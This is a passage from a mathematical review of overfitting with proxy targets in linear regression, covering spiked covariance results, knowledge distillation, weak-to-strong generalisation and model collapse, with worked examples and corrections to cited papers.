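| 10 | 11 | 9.0 | 82% |
| 98 | 99 | 25.0 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 8.2 | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 0.97 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 100,001 | 0.10 | 0.0001% |

The fit barely captures a weak spike, so strengthening the spike mostly adds variance that the model fails to predict. The error peaks at $\gamma = \varphi - 2$, where it equals $\varphi/4$. Beyond that, the missing part of the coefficient is roughly $\varphi/\gamma$. Squaring this and multiplying by the variance gives an error of about $\varphi^2/\gamma$, which is small only when $\gamma$ is much larger than $\varphi^2$.

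Li and Sonthalia classify overfitting by how the excess risk behaves as $\varphi$ goes to infinity. If $\gamma$ stays fixed, the risk tends to $1+\gamma$ and overfitting is tempered. If $\gamma$ goes to infinity more slowly than $\varphi^2$, the risk also goes to infinity and overfitting is catastrophic. If $\gamma = k\varphi^2$ for some constant $k$, the risk tends to $1/k$ and overfitting is tempered. If $\gamma$ grows faster than $\varphi^2$, the risk tends to zero and overfitting is benign. When the overlap is partial, this last limit is $1-b^2$ instead of zero, because the model never learns the part of the target that lies in the bulk.

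The last column of the table falls throughout, so "catastrophic" is a strong word for the middle of this sequence. At $\gamma = 98$, where the absolute error is largest, the model explains three-quarters of the target's variance, compared with 1 percent for a target orthogonal to the spike. The error goes to infinity because the target's variance does. The absolute error matters to someone who pays for errors in fixed units, such as dollars, but a stronger spike is always better for ranking or relative accuracy.

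A second scaling in the paper sets $\gamma = p$, so that the spike has as much variance as all the bulk directions together. The excess risk for $\varphi > 1$ is then $(1-1/\varphi)(1-b^2) + \sigma^2/(\varphi-1)$, and greater overlap always lowers this risk.

A spike can be clearly visible in the training data and still be too weak for overlap to lower the absolute error. It is visible when the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance separates from the others. Li and Sonthalia place this transition at $\gamma = (1+\sqrt\varphi)^2$, but their earlier 2024 paper quotes a theorem that puts the threshold at $1+\sqrt\varphi$ and gives $(1+\sqrt\varphi)^2$ as the size of the largest sample eigenvalue at that point. The later paper seems to have confused the two. At $\varphi = 9$ these thresholds are 16 and 4, while overlap lowers the absolute error only above $\gamma = 63$.

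A ridge penalty does not remove the problem. Li and Sonthalia tried penalties from 0 up to $p\varphi$ with $\gamma = \varphi$, and the error along the spike kept growing with every penalty. This is expected because the error comes from too much shrinkage, and a positive penalty adds more. They did not try negative penalties, which Kobak and colleagues had found useful for data of this kind. For $\varphi = \gamma = 100$ and no noise, the ridge formula gives an excess risk of 2.7 at $\lambda = -80$, compared with 25.0 without a penalty. But this penalty is close to the limit of $-81$, where the fit becomes unstable.

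### Labels that weigh the spike and the bulk differently

Theorem 2 covers the case where $\alpha_Z$ and $\alpha_A$ differ but stay the same in use. For $\varphi < 1$ the error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\varphi}{1-\varphi} + \frac{b^2(\alpha_Z-\alpha_A)^2}{1-\varphi}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma} .$$

When the features are normally distributed, the second term arises because the best prediction from $x$ is linear and what remains acts like extra label noise with variance $b^2(\alpha_Z-\alpha_A)^2\,\gamma/(1+\gamma)$. No model can predict this noise in the test outcomes, and in the training labels it makes the fit less stable. The error therefore has a double-descent peak at $\varphi = 1$ even when the labels contain no recording errors.

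For $\varphi > 1$, write $\Delta = \alpha_Z - \alpha_A/\varphi$. The error is

$$\alpha_A^2\left(1-\frac1\varphi\right) + \frac{\sigma^2}{\varphi-1} + b^2\,\frac{\gamma\,\Delta^2}{\gamma+\varphi}\left[\frac{\varphi}{\varphi-1}\cdot\frac{\gamma+\varphi^2}{\gamma+\varphi} - \frac{2\alpha_A}{\Delta}\right] .$$

With positive weights, more overlap lowers the error when

$$\frac1\varphi \;<\; \frac{\alpha_Z}{\alpha_A} \;<\; \frac{3\varphi^2 - \gamma + 2\varphi\gamma - 2\varphi}{\varphi\,(\varphi^2+\gamma)} .$$

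At the lower limit, the spike weight equals $\alpha_A/\varphi$, the fraction of the bulk coefficients that the interpolator learns anyway, so the spike has no effect on the average fit or the error. A somewhat larger weight lengthens the fit along $u$, which also brings it closer to the bulk coefficient. Above the upper limit, the part of the spike that the model does not fit adds more error than this improvement removes.

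For $\gamma = \varphi$ the range runs from 0.5 to 1.17 at $\varphi = 2$, and from 0.05 to 0.23 at $\varphi = 20$. With $\gamma = p$ it runs from $1/\varphi$ to $2 - 1/\varphi$, so it widens as features multiply. A label that depends half as strongly on the spike as on the bulk shows how the effect can come and go. With $\gamma = \varphi$, overlap helps if there are between 2 and about 8.3 features per example, and hurts outside that range. (The paper's text attributes these limits to a ratio of 2, but they follow from a ratio of 1/2, which is also what its plot uses.)

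If the spike is much stronger than $\varphi^2$ and the target lies entirely along it, the error tends to $(\alpha_Z-\alpha_A)^2$ as $\varphi$ grows. Li and Sonthalia call this overfitting tempered because they subtract only the label noise when computing excess risk. With normally distributed features, though, no predictor could avoid this error, so the overfitting is benign if excess risk excludes all unavoidable error.

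### A proxy with the wrong spike weight

Theorems 3 and 4 deal with proxies. The part that matters most is the error along the spike, which for $\varphi > 1$ is

$$\gamma\, b^2\left[\,D_Z + \left(\alpha_Z - \frac{\alpha_A}{\varphi}\right)\frac{\varphi}{\gamma+\varphi}\right]^2 .$$

The second term in the brackets comes from shrinkage and becomes negligible once $\gamma$ is much larger than $\varphi$. The first term, $D_Z$, is the proxy's error in the spike weight, and it remains however strong the spike is. Since $\gamma$ multiplies the whole expression, the error eventually grows in proportion to the spike's strength. Without a target gap, a sufficiently strong spike would remove the error.

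Suppose the target lies along the spike, with $\varphi = 100$, $\gamma = 10{,}000$, no label noise and both true weights equal to 1. Training on true labels gives an excess risk of 0.97. Training on a proxy gives 118 if its spike weight is 0.9 and 80 if it is 1.1. The overstated weight adds less risk because shrinkage offsets part of the overstatement. With unlimited data the offset disappears, and both proxies give an excess risk of 100, the misalignment floor.

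Theorem 4 covers the extreme case $\gamma = p$. If the spike weights differ and the target overlaps the spike, the excess risk is infinite at every aspect ratio $\varphi \neq 1$; the theorem excludes $\varphi = 1$. More proxy data cannot help, because the floor grows without bound as $p$ does.

As before, these are absolute errors. An excess risk of 118 is 1.2 percent of the variance of a target whose variance is 10,001, and that share would barely change with a still stronger spike. The proxy also fails in relative terms if the true target doesn't depend on the spike. Suppose that the true weights are $\tilde\alpha_Z = 0$ and $\tilde\alpha_A = 1$, and that the proxy's only mistake is a spike weight of 0.1. With $\gamma = 10{,}000$ and unlimited data, the model's error is about 100 times that of always predicting zero, because the spike's large variance magnifies the small mistake in its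 weight.

### When the error in the spike weight cancels

According to Theorem 3, overfitting is catastrophic whenever the spike weights differ, the target overlaps the spike and $\gamma$ grows without limit. There is an exception when the two terms in the brackets of the formula above cancel. This can happen when $\gamma$ is proportional to $\varphi$, because the interpolator then learns a roughly fixed fraction of the spike weight, and a proxy that overstates the weight by the right factor offsets this shrinkage.

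At $\varphi = \gamma = 100$, the interpolator learns about half of the spike weight. For a target along the spike whose true weights are both 1, again without label noise, training on true labels gives an excess risk of 25.0, while training on a proxy with a spike weight of 2 gives 1.0. The basic identity splits this 1.0 into an error on the proxy of 99.0, a floor of 99.0 and a target-alignment term of $-197.0$.

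This cancellation depends on having the right amount of data. With $\gamma$ still at 100, the same proxy has the following errors.

| Features per example (φ) | Excess risk with the proxy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 67.8 |
| 100 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 69.5 |
| 0 (unlimited data) | 99.0 |

Ten times as many proxy labels would raise the error from 1.0 to 69.5. Without true labels, it would be hard to choose the number of proxy labels that gives the lowest error, because that number depends on how much the proxy overstates the spike.

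The theorem has another exception when the true target has no spike weight and $\gamma$ grows more slowly than $\varphi^{2/3}$, because the model learns too little of the spike for the mistake to matter. When $\gamma$ grows faster than $\varphi$, the theorem holds as stated.

### A proxy with the wrong bulk weight

Now suppose that the proxy has the correct spike weight, $\alpha_Z = \tilde\alpha_Z$, and only its bulk weight is wrong. With $\gamma = p$, Theorem 4 gives the limit of the excess risk as $\varphi$ goes to infinity:

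$$b^2\,(\alpha_Z^2 - 2\,\tilde\alpha_A\,\alpha_Z) + \tilde\alpha_A^2 .$$

The limit does not depend on the proxy's bulk weight $\alpha_A$. For a target entirely along the spike, the limit is $(\alpha_Z - \tilde\alpha_A)^2$, which is zero if the true target weights the spike and the bulk equally, however inaccurate the proxy's bulk weight is.

The paper's formulas also show how fast the harm disappears. If every weight except $\alpha_A$ equals 1, the target lies along the spike and there is no label noise, the excess risk for $\varphi > 1$ is

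$$\frac{(\alpha_A-1)^2}{\varphi-1} .$$

A proxy with bulk weight $\alpha_A$ has exactly the excess risk that label noise with variance $(\alpha_A-1)^2$ would cause. Along such a strong spike, the bulk's contribution is a small random fluctuation that the model cannot separate from the spike. Giving the bulk more weight makes the labels noisier without shifting the coefficient the model learns. A proxy with a bulk weight of 5 has an excess risk of 4 at $\varphi = 5$ and 0.16 at $\varphi = 101$. The equivalence still holds below $\varphi = 1$, so this error also goes to zero as the amount of data grows.

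When the target is instead orthogonal to the spike, its coefficients lie entirely in the bulk, and the interpolator learns only a fraction $1/\varphi$ of them. If the proxy's bulk weight is 5 instead of the true 1, the excess risk at $\varphi = 100$ is 1.15, slightly worse than the 0.99 from training on true labels. Neither model is useful, since always predicting zero gives an excess risk of 1. With unlimited data, the model learns the wrong weight in full, and its excess risk rises to 16. The error in the bulk weight does little harm at $\varphi = 100$ only because the model has learned so little, so the harm appears only with more data. Nguyen and colleagues found the same delay for gaps in low-variance features.

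### Does the target have to overlap the spike?

The October 2025 preprint by Li and Sonthalia seems to contradict itself about when overfitting is catastrophic. For $\gamma = p$ and unequal spike weights, its summary table lists overfitting as catastrophic when the target is orthogonal to the spike. The theorem in the text states that the risk is infinite whenever the spike weights differ, without mentioning overlap. The version published at ICLR 2026 corrects the table, which now requires that the target *not* be orthogonal to the spike. Theorem 4 still omits this condition, but its proof shows that the condition is needed. The term that goes to infinity contains the factor $b^2$, so it vanishes for an orthogonal target. In that case, neither the proxy nor the true target depends on the spike, so the spike's weight has no effect.

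The theorem also assumes that $b$ stays fixed as $p$ grows. If the target's direction were random, $b^2$ would be about $1/p$. This would cancel the growing factor $\gamma = p$, so the error from a wrong spike weight would stay finite. The infinite risk therefore applies to targets with a real connection to the dominant direction.

One more entry in the published table looks wrong. It states that a proxy never leads to benign overfitting except when $\gamma = p$. The terms in the proof of Theorem 3 give a different answer for a target along the spike with $\alpha_Z = \tilde\alpha_Z = \tilde\alpha_A$. If $\gamma$ grows faster than $\varphi^2$, they add up to zero in the limit, just as they do in Theorem 4. (The list of limits at the end of that proof has $\alpha_A$ where the terms before it have $\tilde\alpha_A$, which may be how the mistake arose.)

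With these corrections, the results for a target entirely along the spike are as follows, provided the true target weighs spike and bulk equally.

| Spike strength as φ goes to infinity | No target gap | Wrong bulk weight | Wrong spike weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | Tempered | Tempered | Tempered |
| Grows more slowly than φ² | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | Catastrophic, unless shrinkage cancels the error |
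| Grows in proportion to φ² | Tempered | Tempered | Catastrophic |
| Grows faster than φ² | Benign | Benign | Catastrophic |

An analyst can estimate the dominant direction from the features alone. With a small budget for true labels, the analyst should first check how strongly the true target depends on that direction.

### Experiments with neural networks

Li and Sonthalia also tested whether the effect of overlap reverses in nonlinear models. They trained three-layer ReLU networks, with hidden layers 1,000 units wide, on 500 examples with 750 features. The spike had about as much total variance as the bulk. They varied the angle between the target and the spike and averaged each result over 50 runs.

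According to the paper's text, overlap raised the error when the spike weight was 0.1, lowered it at 1 and raised it again at 10. This matches the linear theory, which predicts that at $\varphi = 1.5$, with $\gamma = p$ and a bulk weight of 1, overlap helps for spike weights between about 0.67 and 1.33. But according to the plot captions, overlap helped at 0.1 and had mixed effects at 1, and the largest weight was 4 instead of 10. The evidence for the lower end of the range is therefore unclear, but according to both the text and the captions, a large spike weight makes overlap harmful.

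The networks were also trained for only 100 steps, at a learning rate of 0.0001. The theory describes models that fit their training labels exactly, and the networks may not have trained long enough to do so. The paper reports only the test error, which doesn't show whether they did.

A second experiment used MNIST digit images with an artificial spike added, and labels generated with spike and bulk weights of 1 or 4. The networks were trained for 1,000 steps, and the reported pattern was similar. This is a harder test of the theory because pixel values in real images are correlated and the bulk no longer has equal variance in every direction.

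Both experiments support the claim that overlap with a dominant direction can help or hurt a nonlinear model. They used the same weights in training and in use, so they do not test a proxy target. Only the linear theory supports the prediction that an error in the spike weight does far more damage than an error in the bulk weight.

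## Labels produced by another model

A proxy target can also come from another model. In knowledge distillation, a *teacher* model labels the training examples of a *student* model, and these labels are called *surrogate labels*. Developers often do this because it is cheaper than paying people and faster than waiting for outcomes. In the linear model, the teacher's coefficients are $\beta_P$, so the formulas for a proxy target apply unchanged. Unlike with a measured proxy, developers can choose the teacher and therefore the target gap.

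Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024), in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, work out which teacher gives the lowest error on the true target when the student is a minimum-norm interpolator. When features outnumber examples, the best teacher's coefficients usually differ from the true ones, even though any such difference adds a misalignment floor.

### Why the true labels are usually not the best ones

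Without a penalty, the average fit keeps a fraction $k_j = s_j/(s_j+\mu)$ of the label's coefficient in principal direction $j$, where $s_j$ is the variance in that direction. These fractions add up to $n$, so the model has a fixed budget to spread over $p$ directions, and most of it goes to the strong ones. Regrouping the four parts of the ridge formula gives the form that Ildiz and colleagues use:

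$$\text{excess risk} = \sum_{j} s_j\,(k_j\beta_{P,j} - \beta_{T,j})^2 \;+\; v\Big[\sigma^2 + \sum_{j} s_j\,(1-k_j)^2\beta_{P,j}^2\Big] .$$

The first sum is the error of the average fit. The second part is the scatter around that average, and it contains signal as well as noise. The part of the labels that the model fails to fit acts like extra label noise, and the factor $v = d/(1-d)$ determines how much of it ends up in the fit.

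The two parts favour different labels. To minimise the first, the teacher should divide every true coefficient by $k_j$, which cancels the shrinkage exactly. To minimise the second, it should set every coefficient to zero. The best compromise multiplies each true coefficient by

$$m_j = \frac{k_j}{k_j^2 + v\,(1-k_j)^2} .$$

This multiplier is above 1 when $k_j > d$ and below 1 when $k_j < d$. Since $d = \sum_j k_j^2 / \sum_j k_j$ is a weighted average of the fractions, the best teacher scales up the directions that the student learns better than average and scales down the rest. The multipliers depend only on the feature variances and the sample size. Label noise adds $\sigma^2 v$ to the risk regardless of the multipliers.

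A cruder teacher could keep some true coefficients and drop the others. Keeping a direction adds $(1-k_j)^2/(1-d)$ times its signal variance to the error, and dropping it adds the whole signal variance, so the teacher should drop a direction when $(1-k_j)^2 > 1-d$.

### A worked example

Suppose there are twice as many features as examples and no label noise. Half of the features have variance 1 and half have variance 0.1, and the squared true coefficients add up to 1 in each half. The effective ridge then solves

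$$1 = \frac{1}{1+\mu} + \frac{0.1}{0.1+\mu},$$

so $\mu = \sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.316$. The student keeps 76 percent of each strong coefficient and 24 percent of each weak one, which gives $d \approx 0.635$ and $v \approx 1.74$.

| Labels | Multiplier, strong half | Multiplier, weak half | Risk from strong half | Risk from weak half | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 1 | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.316 |
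| True, weak half dropped | 1 | 0 | 0.158 | 0.100 | 0.258 |
| Best possible | 1.12 | 0.23 | 0.148 | 0.095 | 0.243 |

Most of the improvement comes from the weak half of the features. With true labels, the student learns about a quarter of the weak coefficients, which lowers the error of the average fit on those features from 0.100 to 0.058. But the part it doesn't learn adds 0.100 of variance, more than the 0.042 reduction, so the student would do better if its labels did not depend on the weak features.

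The basic identity also explains this gain. The best labels are easier to learn than the true ones, so the student's error on the proxy is 0.207 rather than 0.316. The floor then adds 0.075, and the target-alignment term subtracts 0.039.

Surrogate labels can beat true ones because they contain information that the true labels lack. Whoever produces them must know how much of each true label comes from the strong features and how much from the weak ones. Suppose the true coefficients are independent normal draws with equal variance, which is consistent with the example. The minimum-norm interpolator is then the best possible estimate from noiseless true labels, because it is the average of all coefficient vectors that fit them, weighted by their probability. Changing the penalty, the other way to adjust shrinkage, therefore could not get below 0.316.

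### Limits of the gain

With more examples than features, least squares without a penalty has no shrinkage for the teacher's labels to offset. Its variance depends on the labels only through their noise, so a teacher with the wrong coefficients adds error that more data cannot remove, without reducing any other error. If the sample in the example doubled and the student still trained on the "best" labels, its excess risk would be 0.075, compared with zero for noiseless true labels.

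There is also no gain if all the features have the same variance. Every $k_j$ then equals $1/\varphi$, so the two effects cancel and every multiplier is 1.

The gain doesn't grow with the sample either. Ildiz and colleagues study a common model of real data, in which each direction's variance and signal fall as powers of its rank. The excess risk then falls as a power of $n$, which researchers call a scaling law, and the exponent is the same for the best labels as for true ones. In the case they plot, the variance of direction $j$ is $1/j^2$ and its share of the signal is proportional to $1/j^{1.5}$. With infinitely many features and no noise, their formulas imply that the risk falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for both kinds of label. The best labels lower it by about 38 percent at every large sample size, a reduction that would otherwise take about 2.6 times as many true labels. Smaller samples call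 for simpler labels, since in this case the best teacher amplifies roughly the first $0.64n$ directions, and a teacher that can only keep or drop directions should keep about the first $0.99n$.

Real teachers rarely come close to this ideal. Suppose the teacher in the example is itself a minimum-norm interpolator, trained on as many true labels as the student has surrogate ones. Its estimates average 76 percent of each strong coefficient and 24 percent of each weak one. That is nearly the right multiplier for the weak half, but the multiplier for the strong half should be above 1. The student then shrinks all the coefficients again, so its excess risk is at least 0.331, higher than the teacher's 0.316.

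Ildiz and colleagues also ran a test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a large image network already trained on other images, on the predictions of small three-layer networks. The students classified images more accurately than their teachers at all three teacher sizes, but less accurately than the same ResNet-50 fine-tuned on true labels. Ildiz and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the small networks not selecting features in the way the theory recommends. That is plausible, but the experiment did not measure which features the teachers used, and ordinary labelling mistakes could have had the same effect.

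### Weak-to-strong generalisation

The CIFAR-10 students are an example of *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a student outperforms the weaker teacher that labels its data. Burns and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023 because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves, and a weak teacher can stand in for the human supervisor. In their experiments, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2 model performed about as well as GPT-3.5.

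In regression, a teacher first fits $n_t$ true labels. It then labels $n_s$ new inputs, and the student trains on these alone. Since the teacher's fitted coefficients are now $\beta_P$, the misalignment floor is the teacher's own excess risk. The error on the proxy is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's, which researchers call the *misfit*. The basic identity becomes

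$$\text{student's excess risk} = \text{teacher's excess risk} + \text{misfit} + \text{target-alignment term} .$$

A student that copies its teacher perfectly has zero misfit and the same risk as the teacher. To have lower risk, it must differ from the teacher in a way that makes the target-alignment term negative and larger in magnitude than the misfit.

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variance 1 and the true coefficients are $(1, 0)$. The teacher has learned $(1.2, 0.5)$, so its excess risk is $0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29$. Given plenty of teacher labels, a student that has only the first feature learns a coefficient of 1.2. Its misfit is 0.25, its target-alignment term is $-0.50$ and its excess risk is 0.04. The student has the same error as the teacher on the first feature but avoids the teacher's error on the second, because it cannot use that feature.

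### The misfit inequality

In this example the student's gain equals the misfit exactly. Charikar and colleagues, and later Mulgund and Pabbaraju, proved a general version:

$$\text{student's risk} \;\le\; \text{teacher's risk} - \text{misfit} + \text{residual} .$$

The residual is zero when the student is the closest model to the teacher within a convex set that contains the truth. A set of models is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. For squared error, the proof uses Pythagoras's theorem. At the student, the line to the teacher and the line to any other model in the set form an angle of at least 90 degrees, so the student is closer than the teacher to every model in the set, including the truth.

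Classifiers usually violate the convexity condition. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, remove it by averaging over repeated training of both models. For squared error, let $S$ and $T$ be the average risks of student and teacher and $M$ the average misfit. Then

$$S \;\le\; T - M + 2\sqrt{S\,Q} ,$$

where $Q$ is the mean squared difference between the student's prediction and the average prediction of all the teachers that could have produced that student. If the student matches this average, $Q$ is zero and the student's gain is exactly $M$. The result is a form of the bias-variance decomposition: replacing a random prediction by its average removes the variance and leaves the bias.

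Anyone can compute the misfit without true labels, but the misfit alone does not determine the gain. The inequality also involves $Q$, which depends on teachers that nobody trained, and $S$, which depends on the truth. In the earlier example of the half-strength fit, the misfit was the same whether the proxy exaggerated or understated the first coefficient, but the fit did better than a perfect copy of the proxy in the first case and worse in the second.

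Xu and colleagues give a ridge example in which $Q$ goes to zero. The teacher's coefficients scatter around a fixed average with variance $B$ each, and a very wide student trains on fewer teacher labels than the teacher has features. The misfit and the gain both tend to $B(1 - n_s/p)$. But the example's assumptions keep the length of the average coefficient vector bounded while the total scatter grows with $p$, so nearly everything the teacher predicts is noise. The student beats the teacher because it learns only part of that noise, and a model that always predicted zero would beat both.

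### Students that correct a teacher's penalty

A student can also beat its teacher by shrinking the teacher's coefficients when they are too large. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses a teacher and student that both use ridge regression on uncorrelated features of equal variance. The true coefficients are random with no preferred direction. The paper proves that the student can beat the teacher only if the teacher's ridge penalty was below its optimum.

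The slope from regressing the true target on the teacher's predictions explains why. With plenty of teacher labels, a ridge student multiplies all of the teacher's coefficients by the same factor, between 0 and 1. This shrinkage helps only if the slope is below 1, meaning that the teacher's predictions vary too much. The slope is 1 at the teacher's best penalty and above 1 at larger penalties, so in both cases further shrinkage increases the error.

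Let the true coefficients have length 1 and the noise variance be 0.5, and suppose the teacher trains without a penalty on two examples per feature. Its excess risk is 0.5 and the slope is 2/3. A student with unlimited teacher labels and a penalty of 0.5 shrinks the coefficients to two-thirds of their size, which lowers the excess risk to 0.33. But the teacher could have reached 0.28 with a penalty of 0.25, which would have shrunk the coefficients most in directions that the training sample covered poorly. The student can recover only the teacher's finished coefficients and has to shrink them all equally.

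The student's own sample size matters too. If it has more teacher labels than features, any sufficiently small penalty beats an under-penalised teacher. With fewer labels than features, the student loses part of what the teacher knows, so the teacher has to be considerably worse before the student can win. A student with no penalty then needs a slope below 1/2, the same threshold that decides whether more proxy data helps. The best penalty relaxes this only a little, to about 0.57 when there are two features per teacher label. No student of that size could beat the teacher in the example. (The condition printed in the paper for this case has the student winning when the teacher is close to its best penalty. That contradicts the paper's own error formula, from which the thresholds here follow.)

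Moniri and Hassani then give the student a penalty that hardly penalises one direction, which they interpret as learned from earlier training on related tasks. If this direction correlates with the true coefficients, the student can beat even a teacher with the best ordinary penalty. In the example with unlimited teacher labels, the student's excess risk is 0.19 at a correlation of 0.9, compared with 0.28 for the best teacher. At a correlation of 0.5, the improvement is less than 0.01. As with the best surrogate labels, a large gain over good use of the true labels requires information from another source.

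### Teacher errors that average out

Teacher and student often represent the same input differently. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, give the example of identifying a car's make, which one model might do from the logo and another from the shape of the body. If the teacher uses body shape, noise in its training labels causes mistakes that depend on body shape. For a student that uses only the logo, these mistakes are unrelated to the features it uses, so they act like random label noise and average out.

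Dong and colleagues calculate this for regression without a penalty, with more examples than relevant features. The teacher uses $p_t$ feature directions, the student uses $p_s$, and they share $q$. (The formal definition of $q$ also counts partial overlaps.) The variances are

$$\text{teacher: } \frac{\sigma^2 p_t}{n_t - p_t - 1}, \qquad \text{student: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n_t - p_t - 1}\left[q + \frac{p_s}{n_s}(p_t - q)\right] .$$

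The student inherits all of the teacher's variance in the directions they share, however many labels the teacher produces. The variance in the teacher's other directions falls in proportion to $1/n_s$. The table uses 200 teacher directions, 100 student directions and 401 true labels, and gives each variance as a multiple of $\sigma^2$.

| Model | 10 shared directions | 90 shared directions |
|---|---|---|
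| Teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Student, 1,000 teacher labels | 0.145 | 0.505 |
| Student, unlimited teacher labels | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Student's features, trained on the 401 true labels | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The student beats its teacher whether their features overlap a little or a lot, but it beats a copy of itself trained on the teacher's original data only when the overlap is small. Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with these feature counts and overlaps. When they increased $n_t$, training directly on the true labels eventually beat training on the teacher's labels, even with little overlap. They also predicted people's ages from photographs, using one strong student and several teachers. The student generally recovered more of the available improvement when its features overlapped less with the teacher's.

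Dong and colleagues bound the student's bias by the teacher's bias plus the error of the best model the student's features allow, so the student may inherit all of the teacher's bias. In simulations where the label noise was no larger than these systematic errors, the student was sometimes no more accurate than the teacher.

For a student with only one teacher, all the teacher's mistakes belong to the target gap $\delta$, including those that came from noise, because they are fixed once the teacher has finished training. More labels from that teacher remove only the mistakes that the student cannot represent. The variance in the shared directions differs from one teacher to another, so averaging it out takes several teachers. Xu and colleagues trained several copies of a small language model on separate parts of a set of product reviews and averaged their labels. Students trained on the averaged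 labels had a lower test loss than students of a single teacher, mainly because the variance fell. But bias was the larger part of the loss, and averaging did little to reduce it. Similarly, if every teacher had learned from health costs, averaging their labels would estimate cost more precisely without bringing the estimate closer to need.

A student may still compensate for something its teacher never learned. Moniri and Hassani study a target with an easy and a hard component. The teacher learns only the easy one, and the student has already learned the hard one in earlier training. They prove that after one training step on the teacher's labels, the student's weights align with both components, but they do not prove that its test error is lower. They also caution that too much training on the teacher's labels could make the student forget the hard component.

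### Spurious correlations

The inputs that the teacher labels also matter. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies data with a majority and a minority group, such as photos of cows on grass and photos of cows on sand. The background does not affect the true label, but the teacher's features mix it with the animal. The minority's share can differ between the teacher's labelled data, the student's unlabelled data and the test data.

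With enough teacher labels, the student always has lower excess risk than the teacher if minority examples make up the same share of the student's inputs as of the teacher's data. If the shares differ, the student can do worse than the teacher even with unlimited labels. For example, suppose minority examples make up 40 percent of the teacher's data and half of the test data. The teacher's features combine the animal with one aspect of the background, the student's use a different aspect, and the squared distance between the two groups' backgrounds is 20 times the variance within a group. In units of $\sigma^2$ times the ratio of animal features to true labels, the teacher's excess risk is 2.2. With unlimited teacher labels, the student's is 1.0 if 40 percent of its inputs come from the minority, 1.2 if half do, and 2.8 if only 10 percent do.

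Balanced inputs are worse than inputs with the teacher's own imbalance, even though the test data are balanced, because a regression is most precise near the average of its training data. A student that cannot represent the teacher's dependence on the background learns the teacher's error at the average background of the unlabelled images. This error is smallest where the teacher had the most training data.

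Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern on four image datasets. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, the student gained more as its unlabelled images became more balanced. When the teacher had learned from the original data, where the minority share was between 0 and 5 percent, the student gained when its unlabelled images had that same share, and gained less as they became more balanced. They then retrained each student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss function less sensitive to wrong labels. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of models, datasets and group shares.

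The theory covers only error caused by noise in the teacher's labels. It assumes that both models can represent the truth exactly, so this error would disappear if the teacher had enough data. If the teacher systematically relied on the background because its own labels depend on it, matching the group shares could not remove the resulting bias.

### What the student is compared with

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a student's error can fall with a better exponent than its teacher's. This seems to conflict with the finding by Ildiz and colleagues that surrogate labels cannot improve the exponent.

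Wu and colleagues study ridge regression on random features, which are fixed nonlinear functions of the input chosen at random. They assume that the variances and the signal follow power laws, and study how each error changes with $n_t$, the number of true labels the teacher had. In one case, the teacher has many features and almost no penalty. It fits about as many directions as it has examples, including their noise, and its error does not fall as $n_t$ grows. A student with a suitable penalty and at least $n_t$ labels from the teacher can still reach the best error exponent available to any ridge model of this kind. If the variance of direction $j$ is $1/j^2$ and its share of the signal is proportional to $1/j^3$, the student should keep only about $n_t^{1/3}$ directions. Its error then falls as $n_t^{-2/3}$, so ten times as many true labels reduce it by a factor of about 4.6.

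This student outperforms its teacher by removing variance. Wu and colleagues also find cases where the teacher's labels contain no noise and the student still improves the exponent. They call this bias reduction. It requires the student to have more random features than the teacher, and the teacher's error to come mostly from having too few. That error depends on the teacher's random draw of features, so it varies much like noise, and a student with different features and a stronger effective penalty can suppress it.

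But no student improves on the exponent of a teacher with the best penalty and enough features. Wu and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier negative result to regularisation and the number of features. The baselines also differ. Ildiz and colleagues compare a student trained on the best possible surrogate labels with the same student trained on true labels, whereas Wu and colleagues compare a student with its own teacher, which may be badly tuned. Both results can therefore hold.

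| Setting | Compared with its own teacher | Compared with good use of true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ildiz and colleagues, best possible labels | Not the comparison they make | Lower risk when $p > n$ and variances differ, same exponent |
| Ildiz and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Student wins | Student loses |
| Moniri and Hassani, ordinary ridge | Student can win if the teacher's penalty is too small | Student never beats the best-tuned teacher |
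| Moniri and Hassani, well-aligned penalty | Student can win | Student can beat the best-tuned teacher |
| Dong and colleagues, noise dominates | Student wins with enough teacher labels | Student can win if the features overlap little |
| Wu and colleagues | Better exponent if the teacher is badly tuned | No better exponent than the best-tuned teacher |

Which column matters depends on whether the developer has the true labels. A developer who has them can retune the teacher or train the stronger model on them directly, so a student that only beats a poor teacher is of little use. Someone who can only query a finished teacher can do neither, so an improvement over the teacher is useful to them. They still have to choose the student's penalty, though, and they cannot use the teacher's labels, or any other proxy labels, to do so.

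## Training on a mixture of true and synthetic labels

Most of the models discussed so far were trained on proxy labels alone, but developers often have a mixture of true and proxy labels. Text collected from the web, for example, contains both human writing and the output of earlier language models, and nobody can reliably separate the two. *Model collapse* is the loss of quality that can follow when models train on the output of other models. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) examine whether mixing in true data prevents it. They study regression on a pooled dataset in which a fixed share of the labels follows the wrong coefficients, and prove that the error levels off above zero, however large the dataset.

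The synthetic share $\rho$ is the fraction of training examples whose labels follow $\beta_P$. The other labels follow $\beta_T$. Both groups have the same feature distribution, and the analyst fits one model to all the examples.

### Where the square comes from

With unlimited data, least squares minimises the average error over the two groups,

$$(1-\rho)\,\|b-\beta_T\|_\Sigma^2 + \rho\,\|b-\beta_P\|_\Sigma^2 ,$$

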